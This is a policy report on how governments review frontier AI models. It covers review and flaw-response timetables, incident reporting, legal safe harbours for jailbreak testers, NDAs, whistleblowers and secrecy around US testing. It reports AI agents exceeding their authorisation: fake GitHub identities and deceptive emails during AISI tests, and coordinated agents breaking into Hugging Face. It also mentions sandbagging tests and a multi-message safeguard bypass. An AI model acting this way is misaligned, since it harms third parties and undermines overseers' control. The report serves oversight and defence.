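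The link remained after the correction, but it is based on few cases, since the percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2 to 18 percentage points. Throckmorton's remark also fits poorly with Carpenter's data, in which only 28% of approvals came near a deadline, so the two sides were apparently counting differently.

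Even accurate figures couldn't prove that haste caused the problems. Drugs with worrying trial results may take longer to review, so their approvals would come closer to the deadline even if the reviewers never rushed. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, and some of those were presumably hard cases too, so time pressure plausibly explains at least part of the difference.

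At 30 reviews a year, an AI office would take about ten years to collect as many cases, so it shouldn't wait for evidence from its own reviews. It can ask testers for a provisional conclusion halfway through each review, while there is still time to challenge it. It can also ask a second person to check any decision that changes in the last three days.

### Answering a reported flaw

Attackers may already be using a flaw in a released model when someone reports it, so deadlines should run from the moment the report reaches the intake desk, even if nobody opens it until after the weekend. A single deadline would work badly because a developer can acknowledge a report in minutes but may need months for a lasting repair. The limits in the table are proposals, and staff would choose which column applies after a quick first look.

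| Step | Possibly severe | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge in writing | 1 hour | 1 working day | 1 working day |
| Confirm or reject | 24 hours | 5 working days | 20 working days |
| Put a temporary block in place | 48 hours | 14 days | Not needed |
| Finish the repair or explain the delay | 30 days | 90 days | Next version of the model |

The desk should find out how much harmless work a temporary block interrupts before the deadline for the full repair.

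The clock may pause while the desk waits for information only the reporter has, such as the exact wording of a prompt. It shouldn't pause just because the developer disputes the severity, or a company could gain time by disagreeing. If the reporter doesn't reply within 30 days, the desk can close the case and reopen it if somebody else finds the same technique.

If the developer doesn't answer in time, the desk should pass the case to an outside expert, warn any other developers whose models may share the flaw, and allow the reporter to describe the flaw publicly in general terms. The prompts should stay confidential while they still work on any widely used model.

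Officials need deadlines as well. If an agency restricts a model while it investigates a suspected flaw, the restriction should end unless the agency confirms the flaw within a fixed time. The Fable 5 restriction had no time limit of this kind.

### Reporting an incident

Incident rules apply after something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights. They generally don't cover a jailbreak that has harmed nobody, so Amazon's finding would probably not have triggered any of the deadlines below. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

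| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
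| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Companies that sign the EU code send their reports to the AI Office. In California, most reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a developer must report an imminent danger to a suitable authority, such as the police.

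A deadline's starting point can matter more than its length. The EU code counts from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and California counts from discovery of the incident. A company that investigates slowly can therefore delay its report without missing the deadline. Starting the clock at reasonable suspicion would be better, even though some first reports would turn out to be false alarms.

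An early report can be short if the rules provide for later ones. Under the EU code, a developer sends updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company can therefore report an intrusion before it knows how the intruder got in, so there is little reason to pause the deadline.

The definitions of a reportable incident leave gaps. If the EU code applied to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the closest match would be its five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 mostly defines critical incidents by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. Executive Order 14409 sets no deadline for reporting incidents.

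The penalties also differ. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission can fine them if they don't.

### How many testers a deadline requires

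A deadline is realistic only if the office has enough staff to meet it. The average number of open reviews is the number of submissions per year, multiplied by the days each stays open and divided by 365. If the office receives 30 submissions a year and each stays open for 30 days, it will have about 2.5 reviews open on average. If each stays open for 90 days, it will have about 7.4.

Suppose that each review takes 100 person-days and a tester works 220 days a year. The office then needs about 14 testers on average, whatever the length of the window. But each open review would occupy nearly five testers at once in a 30-day window, which contains about 21 working days, and ten in a 14-day window.

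The office can't plan for the average alone. Even if submissions arrived at random, it would have five or more open reviews on about 10% of days and would need about 24 testers on those days. Companies often time launches to respond to rivals, which makes the peaks higher. Seven open reviews would need about 33 testers. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per tester, a staff of 24 would cost $6 million a year, and CAISI's whole budget is $10 million.

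Shorter checks for minor updates would help most. If 20 of the 30 submissions were updates that needed five days each, the average number of open reviews would fall from 2.5 to about 1.1. Developers could also give the office two months' confidential notice of planned launches, so that it could borrow specialists from other agencies before a busy period.

Reports of flaws need separate staff because they can arrive at any hour. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, and a full-time employee works about 1,760, so the office would need five people. A small office could instead keep people on call at night and bring them in only for reports that might be severe.

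### A model timetable

The timetable below is for a new frontier model whose developer plans to give it to partners on day 30. Model updates would follow a shorter timetable.

| Day | Review office | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | Reserves testers and computing time | Gives confidential notice of the planned launch |
| −2 | Lists anything missing from the submission | Supplies the missing items |
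| 0 | Starts the clock and confirms the end date in writing | Provides working access and a named engineer |
| 1–3 | Tries known attacks and makes urgent checks on government networks | Corrects technical faults |
| 4–14 | Tests abilities and attacks the safeguards, while allied testers begin their own work | Receives serious findings the same day |
| 15 | Writes a provisional conclusion and lists unfinished tests | Responds to the findings |
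| 16–23 | Continues the long tests | Repairs the safeguards |
| 24–27 | Tests the repairs and checks for new false positives | Makes no further changes without telling the office |
| 28 | Sends a draft decision | Has 24 hours to correct factual mistakes |
| 30 | Issues its findings or uses its one extension, with reasons | Releases the model to partners, or waits |
| 44 | Ends any extension | May release the model |

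If the public version has different safeguards, the office would need about five more days to test them before the public launch. For open-weight models, the extension could run to day 60.

A possibly severe flaw in a released model needs a timetable in hours. The clock starts when the report arrives.

| Hour | Testers and officials | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send a one-page summary of the technique and the evidence | Names an engineer who is working on it |
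| 6 | Finish a first attempt to reproduce the flaw | Searches its logs for other people using the technique |
| 12 | Run the same tasks on other companies' models | Proposes a temporary block |
| 24 | Issue a provisional grade and, if it is severe, request or order a temporary restriction | Challenges the grade or begins the block |
| 48 | Attack the temporary block | Reports how much harmless work it stops |
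| 72 | End the restriction, or renew it in writing with the evidence | Can appeal against a renewal |
| 168 | End any renewed restriction, unless officials have justified a longer one under a separate legal power | Restores access |

The first restriction must end by hour 72, a limit based on Rasser's estimate of how long it takes to check one specific claim. If attackers are already causing serious harm, officials may have to act before hour 24. They should still give the developer the one-page summary with the order, and the restriction should end after 72 hours unless they renew it.

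## Legal protection for testers

Testers who fear a lawsuit or a closed account may not report the flaws they find, and a deadline for responding to flaws is useless if nobody reports them. People who look for jailbreaks are especially at risk, because they usually have to break a developer's rules to show that its safeguards fail. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith, within stated rules, from legal action or loss of access.

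### What a tester risks

Suppose a graduate student opens an ordinary account, gets a chatbot to explain one step in making a nerve agent, and then tells the developer how they did it. The table shows what the student risks in the United States.

| Risk | What could happen | Protection today |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the terms of use | The developer sues for breach of contract | None, unless the developer has promised not to sue |
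| Loss of the account | The developer bans the student, perhaps without a refund | None in law, though some companies allow appeals |
| Computer misuse law | Prosecutors bring charges, or the developer sues | Partial, through a Justice Department policy on security research |
| Copyright law | The developer sues over a bypassed access control | Partial for security research, none for other AI testing |
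| Breach of a non-disclosure agreement | The developer sues or withholds a reward | Narrow, mainly for telling officials about suspected lawbreaking |
| Weapons and export law | Prosecutors bring charges over what the student shared | No exemption for testers, so much depends on intent and audience |

An account ban is probably the most likely penalty for testers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist whose tests suggested that its image generator plagiarised existing work. The paper relies partly on informal conversations among researchers. Its examples of legal threats come mostly from computer security and social media research, so it is better evidence of bans than of lawsuits.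 Fear of either can lead researchers to study milder problems, or to choose models they can download and test without an account.

The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers access to a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, so breaking a website's terms is unlikely to be a federal crime by itself. In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The department's definition of such research, quoted by Longpre and colleagues, covers work done only to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw, in a way meant to avoid harm.

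A tester who hijacks their own AI browser agent to expose a weakness fits that definition well. The student may not fit it, because getting a forbidden answer isn't obviously a test of computer security. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne has urged the department to extend it, Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. The student could argue that the law doesn't apply because nobody broke into a computer. That may well be right, but the student might have to pay a lawyer to establish it. The policy also doesn't stop a developer from suing or a state from prosecuting.

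Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. In 2023, researchers asked for an exemption to study harmful, biased or infringing answers from AI systems. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 didn't cover most of this research but some prompts might violate it.

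The U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024. It reasoned in the Federal Register (2024) that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption wouldn't solve them. This is largely correct, since a copyright exemption can't reopen a closed account, but it would have removed one possible lawsuit. The office has begun its next round of exemptions, and its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments. The new three-year period starts in October 2027, so AI testers can't count on an exemption before then.

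Weapons laws depend more on what the tester does with the answers. It is a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. A confidential report to the developer involves neither that intent nor that knowledge. Tests involving nuclear weapons are riskier, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts design information no matter who produces it. Export rules can also apply if the tester sends controlled technical details to a foreign colleague, even one in the same laboratory. These rules generally exempt published information, so a tester who responsibly keeps the answers secret may not qualify for the exemption. In Britain, possessing information useful to terrorists can itself be a crime unless the person has a reasonable excuse.

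### The legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue good-faith testers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under computer misuse law, make no copyright claim against them for bypassing protections, and waive any terms of use that forbid the testing. If someone else sued a tester, the company would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

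Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make "all reasonable efforts to not penalize user accounts" that testers use for such research. It would also offer a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It could not refuse research on the grounds that the results might embarrass it.

In return, testers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Most importantly, the company couldn't be the only one to decide who acted in good faith. If it sued anyway, the tester could ask a court to judge whether they had followed the rules. The student who reported the nerve agent method would probably win such a case, while someone who sold the method to a criminal would not.

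A company can't promise immunity from criminal charges. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommended that governments issue guidelines or, where appropriate, create safe harbours of their own. Three of the same researchers pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but hasn't done the same for AI safety research.

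The technical promise is harder to carry out, because the company has to tell a tester from an attacker when both send forbidden requests. One solution is for universities or non-profit organisations to approve testers. Each organisation would use its own access keys, so the company could trace misuse to that organisation and hold it responsible. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. But companies might accept only a few friendly partners. The alternative is to let anyone test and to review bans afterwards. This is more open, but a ban could interrupt a project for weeks.

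*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on outside flaw reports, offers companies legal wording for a similar promise. Longpre and Appel summarise it as saying that a company should refrain from legal action if there is "no evidence" that the tester broke its rules. This helps testers, who would otherwise have to prove good intentions. The paper also recommends covering both safety and security flaws, and letting people report anonymously while staying in contact with the company.

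### What companies and the EU have adopted

OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. By July 2024, in its published rules on the platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI promised protection for "model issues research" that followed its policy. It did not reward jailbreaks under these rules, so a tester could get legal protection but usually no money. Testers also had to keep their findings secret until OpenAI authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March pays for some attacks that hijack agents, if they work at least half the time, but still excludes general jailbreaks.

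Anthropic's protection is narrower. Its disclosure policy covers people who act in good faith "in our sole determination" and excludes adversarial testing of its models. Yet Anthropic asks people to email it any jailbreaks they find, so it invites the student's report without clearly promising not to sue the student. Its May 2026 public bounty policy has the same gap, although the company promises never to restrict people from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

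HackerOne introduced a standard AI safe harbour in January 2026. Companies that adopt it treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and give limited exemptions from their terms of use (HackerOne, 2026). Under HackerOne's guidance, a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively.

Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. For example, a company that builds a homework tutor on OpenAI's model could authorise tests of its own website but not attacks on OpenAI's model.

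The EU's code of practice contains a safe harbour too. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing or publishing. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or threaten anyone with their findings. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

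The differences matter if, for example, the developer closes the student's account the day after the report and never replies. Suppose the student then publishes a general description of the flaw on day 100, without the prompts or answers.

| Rules | Deciding condition | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | It excludes tests of models, and Anthropic alone judges good faith | No clear protection at any stage |
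| OpenAI's rules of July 2024 | OpenAI must authorise publication | Protection for the testing, but publishing without permission breaks the rules |
| 2024 proposal | Secrecy lasts for an agreed period, usually 90 days | No lawsuit, and the account comes back |
| 2025 proposal | The company needs evidence of a broken rule | No lawsuit if its rules allowed publication by day 100 |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | The developer has adopted it and doesn't judge good faith alone | Protection for the testing; publication depends on the programme's rules |
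| EU code of practice | The tester is an evaluator with access under the code | Probably none, because the student used an ordinary account |

### Non-disclosure agreements

Testers who want to be paid for a biological jailbreak usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Accepted applicants must sign an agreement. In the April version, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

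Anthropic's biology bounty lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose anything else, including the test questions, details of the safeguards and the names of other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely share or publish what participants submit. It could therefore publish a participant's discovery while forbidding the participant to discuss it.

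Some secrecy is necessary. A working prompt could give thousands of people dangerous answers before the developer blocks it, and correct instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous after the developer fixes the model. The test questions need protection too, because they show which knowledge the experts consider most dangerous. But these reasons don't justify keeping secret that a flaw existed, how severe it was or how long the repair took.

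Broad agreements can also drive finders away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a capable tester who wrote that signing one for biology work was "a lot to ask". They warn that some finders will publish jailbreaks on social media instead, and note that Anthropic has acknowledged the risk of a black market if legitimate channels don't pay well.

The proposed agreements would keep only full prompts and harmful answers secret, and would let testers tell government institutions and other affected developers immediately. Currently, a participant in Anthropic's biology bounty who found that a jailbreak also worked on Google's model might breach the agreement by telling Google. Anthropic already allows such reports under its Fable 5 programme and its software bounty, so adopting the proposal would extend a rule it has accepted elsewhere.

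Existing law gives signatories little help. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence to report suspected lawbreaking, but a dangerous jailbreak may not involve any. The exception for governments should therefore name the offices that may receive a report and say that the finder doesn't need to allege lawbreaking. The exception for other developers should cover the jailbreak method but not the harmful answers it produces.

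A confidentiality agreement can affect a flaw's severity grade. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. A lower score can be reasonable, because fewer attackers will learn of a secret technique. But other people may discover the same technique, so the developer shouldn't get a lower grade just by making the finder sign an agreement. Graders should estimate how hard the technique would be to find independently.

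### Employees who report a danger

Employees may know about flaws that no outsider can see, such as a failed test that managers decided to ignore. They don't need permission to use the model, but they can lose their jobs for reporting what they know. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report.

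If a developer's in-house biosecurity tester told CAISI that a model could help someone cause mass deaths, SB 53 would probably protect the tester. It probably wouldn't protect a freelance tester, and it would offer less protection to an accountant who overheard the same facts, because assessing risk isn't part of an accountant's job. It doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers. Other Californian laws protect employees more generally, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law.

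The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Someone who lost a job for reporting could win reinstatement and double back pay. Congress should make clear that the protection covers reporting a suspected danger to a government AI testing office, even if the office later finds that the danger was small.

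The EU's whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. As in California, a report of a danger that breaks no rule is harder to bring under the law.

### Whether a record of a flaw should count in court

A record of a flaw also creates a legal risk for developers, because it can help someone who later suffers harm prove that the company knew. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives companies a perverse incentive to leave reports unanswered. They cite SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, as evidence that companies take the risk seriously. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 but later retreated from that support. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

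Developers may have little incentive to ignore outside reports, because the finder keeps a copy and an unanswered report can hurt the developer more in court than a prompt repair would. Fear of creating evidence better explains why a developer neglects problems that only it knows about, since it can skip a test or leave the result unrecorded without any outsider noticing.

A limited protection could reduce this fear without excusing the flaw. A 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps the required reports out of lawsuits, but not other records of the attack. Similarly, if an AI developer promptly reported a flaw to the intake desk, a court could refuse to admit that report as evidence of negligence. The victim could still use engineers' emails, test results, system logs and a finder's own copy of a report.

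Suppose a developer finds a severe jailbreak on 1 March, reports it on 2 March and blocks it on 3 March. Someone harmed by an attack using it on 2 March could still sue over weak safeguards but couldn't present the report as an admission of fault. If the developer instead did nothing after the report until June, it should lose that protection, because the report would be important evidence of neglect.

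The objection that this excuses negligence has some merit, because a company could report hundreds of vague problems to try to keep them all out of court. The protection should therefore cover only reports specific enough for someone else to reproduce the flaw, and it should end if the developer misses the repair deadline. It also shouldn't limit the damages a victim can win. SB 3444 aimed to limit liability for the harm itself, which would have weakened a company's reason to prevent that harm.

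### Whether safe harbour shelters attackers

The legal safe harbour would rarely protect a criminal who claimed to be a researcher after being caught, because it depends on what the person did. Someone who used a jailbreak to break into a hospital's computers has caused harm and reported nothing, so the developer could still sue and prosecutors could still bring charges. Serious attackers also tend to hide their identities, so a promise not to sue them makes little difference to their plans.

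The technical safe harbour is more open to abuse. A developer can make jailbreaking much harder by closing accounts after a few blocked requests, but a tester may need about 300 tries to check that a repair works 99% of the time. If anyone could avoid a ban by claiming to do research, attackers could make the same claim and get as many tries as testers.

Legal protection should therefore be open to everybody, while protection from automatic bans should require registration. A university or independent body could check applicants and give them research accounts whose activity the developer records. Anthropic similarly gives accepted bounty participants free access to a special version of its latest model, with the live safeguards, for authorised testing. People with ordinary accounts would risk a temporary ban but could appeal. A registered tester could still be malicious, so research accounts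 need usage limits, and the developer should be able to pause one immediately if it sees signs of a real attack.

### A model clause

A developer could adopt the following clause, and a government could require it in testing agreements. The time limits are proposals.

1. **Scope.** This clause protects anyone who tests our models or safeguards in order to find and report flaws, including jailbreaks. We will not sue over this testing. We authorise it under computer misuse and copyright law, and we waive any terms of use that forbid it. We will not close a registered research account because of blocked requests. We will decide an appeal about any other account within five working days.
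2. **Limits on use of results.** Testers must obtain only the dangerous detail they need to prove the flaw. They must store it securely, share it only through the reporting channel and delete it when the case closes. They must not use it to harm anyone, and must not seek out other people's data.
3. **Reporting duty.** Testers must report a possibly severe flaw within 24 hours of confirming it, and any other flaw within 14 days. They may immediately tell the government's intake desk and other affected developers about the method. After a fix, or after 90 days, they may publish a general description. They must keep working prompts and harmful answers confidential.
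4. **Loss of protection.** A tester loses protection by deliberately or recklessly breaking section 2, by publishing a working prompt or harmful answer, or by demanding money for silence. A late report or an honest mistake does not end protection if the tester corrects it promptly. If we disagree with a tester, an independent reviewer will decide, and we must prove our case. We cannot withdraw protection from past testing that followed these rules.

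Under this clause, the student could report the nerve agent method, appeal against the ban and publish a general description on day 100. A finder would lose protection by demanding $50,000 before revealing a jailbreak, but not by applying for an advertised reward of the same size. The student would keep protection after accidentally seeing another user's conversation if they stopped and reported it.

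The clause can't bind prosecutors, but the Justice Department could provide much of the missing protection by stating in writing that its 2022 policy covers good-faith tests of AI safeguards, including tests that produce forbidden answers without breaking into a computer. Congress would have to act to protect testers from state charges or lawsuits by other companies.

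## Holding the reviewers to account

Government testers can miss a danger, favour one company or cause harm themselves. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access for hacking tests and turned off key safeguards. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The institute disclosed the actions itself and is building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner.

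An agency that published nothing could have made the same mistake without the public learning of it. To judge a review, outsiders need to see its rules and some of its results, and need someone they trust to check whatever must stay secret. Both became harder to get in the United States during 2026.

### What the United States stopped publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd accepted that hostile states might steal or sabotage American technology, but argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses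 about unsafe Chinese models. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing. Publication had not resumed by 8 November, according to ABC News.

Both evaluations that Budd cites covered Chinese models, which CAISI could test without any American company's secrets. A duty of confidentiality to developers therefore can't explain why all the reports stopped. The pause might protect CAISI's methods, but nobody has published a reason for it.

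The rules for reviewing American models are secret too. By 1 August, officials had finished the framework that the June executive order called for, and White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that the order doesn't require publication.

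Some of the contents leaked. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several agencies run the review. Another reported provision limits employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, in which case a company might have to stop using its best model internally for up to 30 days. It might instead mean government employees, and companies at the briefing could ask which reading was right.

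### The lawsuit over the framework

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the procedure, the participants, the criteria for access and the legal authority, but not the classified tests. The complaint quotes a White House official who reportedly said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion LegalTech had sued over the Fable 5 controls, supported the case in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026).

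On 30 October, the government refused to release anything, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of records the government supplied.

| Records | Pages | Stated grounds for withholding |
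|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, and internal deliberation or legal privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and commercial confidentiality |

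The grounds vary in strength. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it since. American rules permit this under extra conditions, even after someone has requested a document. The exemption for internal deliberation suits a draft better than a finished framework that officials have presented to companies. The strongest claim is for the partner messages, because the names come from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of this by 6 November.

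Outsiders can learn from the index alone that officials sent companies more than two messages a week about partners "cleared" for early access, although the executive order provides only for the two sides to choose partners together. The index also shows that the government identified only one record on the framework's legal authority, the draft order from May.

FOIA requests are too slow to be the main check on a review. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. By comparison, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in 84 days. A reviewing body should therefore publish its rules and basic figures routinely, without waiting for anyone to sue.

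### What smaller developers object to

Small companies and open-source developers complain that they don't know the rules, while their largest competitors do. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published.

Suppose a company with 40 employees is about to release a strong coding model. It doesn't know whether the model counts as state of the art, so it can't tell whether to offer it for review or how much time to allow for one. A larger rival that attended the briefing can plan its launch months ahead with a banker and a sales team. The small company may also want early access to a rival's model to secure its own software, but there are no published criteria and nowhere to apply.

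Nolan's sources say the framework seems to leave out open-weight models. This spares their developers a review, but the developers fear that customers may come to prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved", even though the government says it approves nothing. Nobody has yet published evidence that customers are switching, and a developer that competes with OpenAI has an interest in describing OpenAI's advantages as unfair.

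The government could address much of the complaint with little effort. It could publish an outline of the criteria, let any developer ask whether a model is covered, and reply in writing within a few days. A developer whose model isn't covered could then show the reply to customers who ask why the government hasn't tested the model.

Published reasons would also protect officials against charges of favouritism. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that restrict how the government may use their technology. Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit, so it isn't neutral. But Anthropic was in that kind of dispute with the Pentagon when it received the Fable 5 directive, and officials had given no written reasons that could dispel the suspicion.

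### The case for secrecy

A developer that knows the questions in a test for dangerous abilities can train its model to get the low score it wants. If the test involved breaking into 50 particular machines, the developer could train the model to fail on those 50 and leave its hacking ability otherwise intact. The model would then look safe, which is worse than having no result.

Results can also help attackers. An attacker who reads that a safeguard fails when a request is split across several messages knows what to try. The names of trusted partners may be sensitive too, because a spy who wanted the less protected Mythos 5 would want to know which hospital or small utility had an account.

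These are good reasons to keep test items, working bypasses and some names secret, but not the procedure, because knowing about a deadline or a right of appeal doesn't help anyone train a model to pass the tests. Publishing an overall score usually reveals little too, since private testers already publish similar measures, such as FAR.AI's prices for jailbreaking leading models. The case for publishing scores is weaker for tests on classified networks or on models without safeguards, because outsiders have no other way to get comparable results.

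Secrecy also stops other testers from correcting the government's mistakes. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation, based on about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that the people now working on this problem can't find out whether the government's review tests for it.

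Those reports came out 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so companies and testers can describe a serious incident in detail fairly soon. But that attack was already over, so a reviewer who finds a bypass in a model due for launch next week should wait until it is fixed before publishing the details.

A reasonable division would look like this.

| Subject | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
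| Procedure | Steps, deadlines, who decides and how to appeal | Names of individual testers |
| Coverage | Criteria in outline, with sample tasks | Exact threshold and current test items |
| Trusted partners | How to qualify, and how many there are in each sector | Names, if the partners ask |
| Reviews | Numbers finished, extended and unfinished, and the time each took | Results that would help someone attack a particular system |
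| Decisions | Legal basis and main reasons | Evidence that describes a working bypass |
| Flaws | That one existed, its grade and the repair time | Working prompts and harmful answers |

If an office reviewed only one model in a quarter and reported one serious finding, everybody would know whose model it was. To avoid this, the office could publish figures once a year, or wait until the developer had released the model and repaired the fault.

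The office can also prove that it didn't change a secret threshold to suit a company. Before testing begins, it would publish a hash of the document that sets the threshold. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and Anthropic uses hashes to prove what an unpublished flaw report contained. An auditor with security clearance could later check that the hash matches the document. The document should include some random text, because otherwise an outsider could discover the threshold by computing the hash for every likely value until one matched.

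### Who the testers answer to

*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI.

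On 8 November, the Associated Press gave a slightly different account, carried by ABC News. Two former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre also needs stability, since one director was hired and fired within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

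One practical argument for the change is that, in June, a tester working beside the national cyber director could have checked Amazon's finding sooner. Testers can also do good work under politicians, as they do at UK AISI, which is part of a government department. Neither news report gives an example of anyone changing a result.

But Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices are the two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Cairncross took part in the calls before the Fable 5 directive. Their new staff would be testing whether the offices' own decisions were justified. An informal arrangement makes this worse because no document shows who may ask for a change to a report.

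Moving staff to the White House could also weaken an existing check. The Commerce Department and the NSA each have an inspector general, an internal watchdog with legal power to demand records, but the White House has none. If CAISI's leaders moved there, the Commerce inspector general might struggle to trace decisions to the people who made them.

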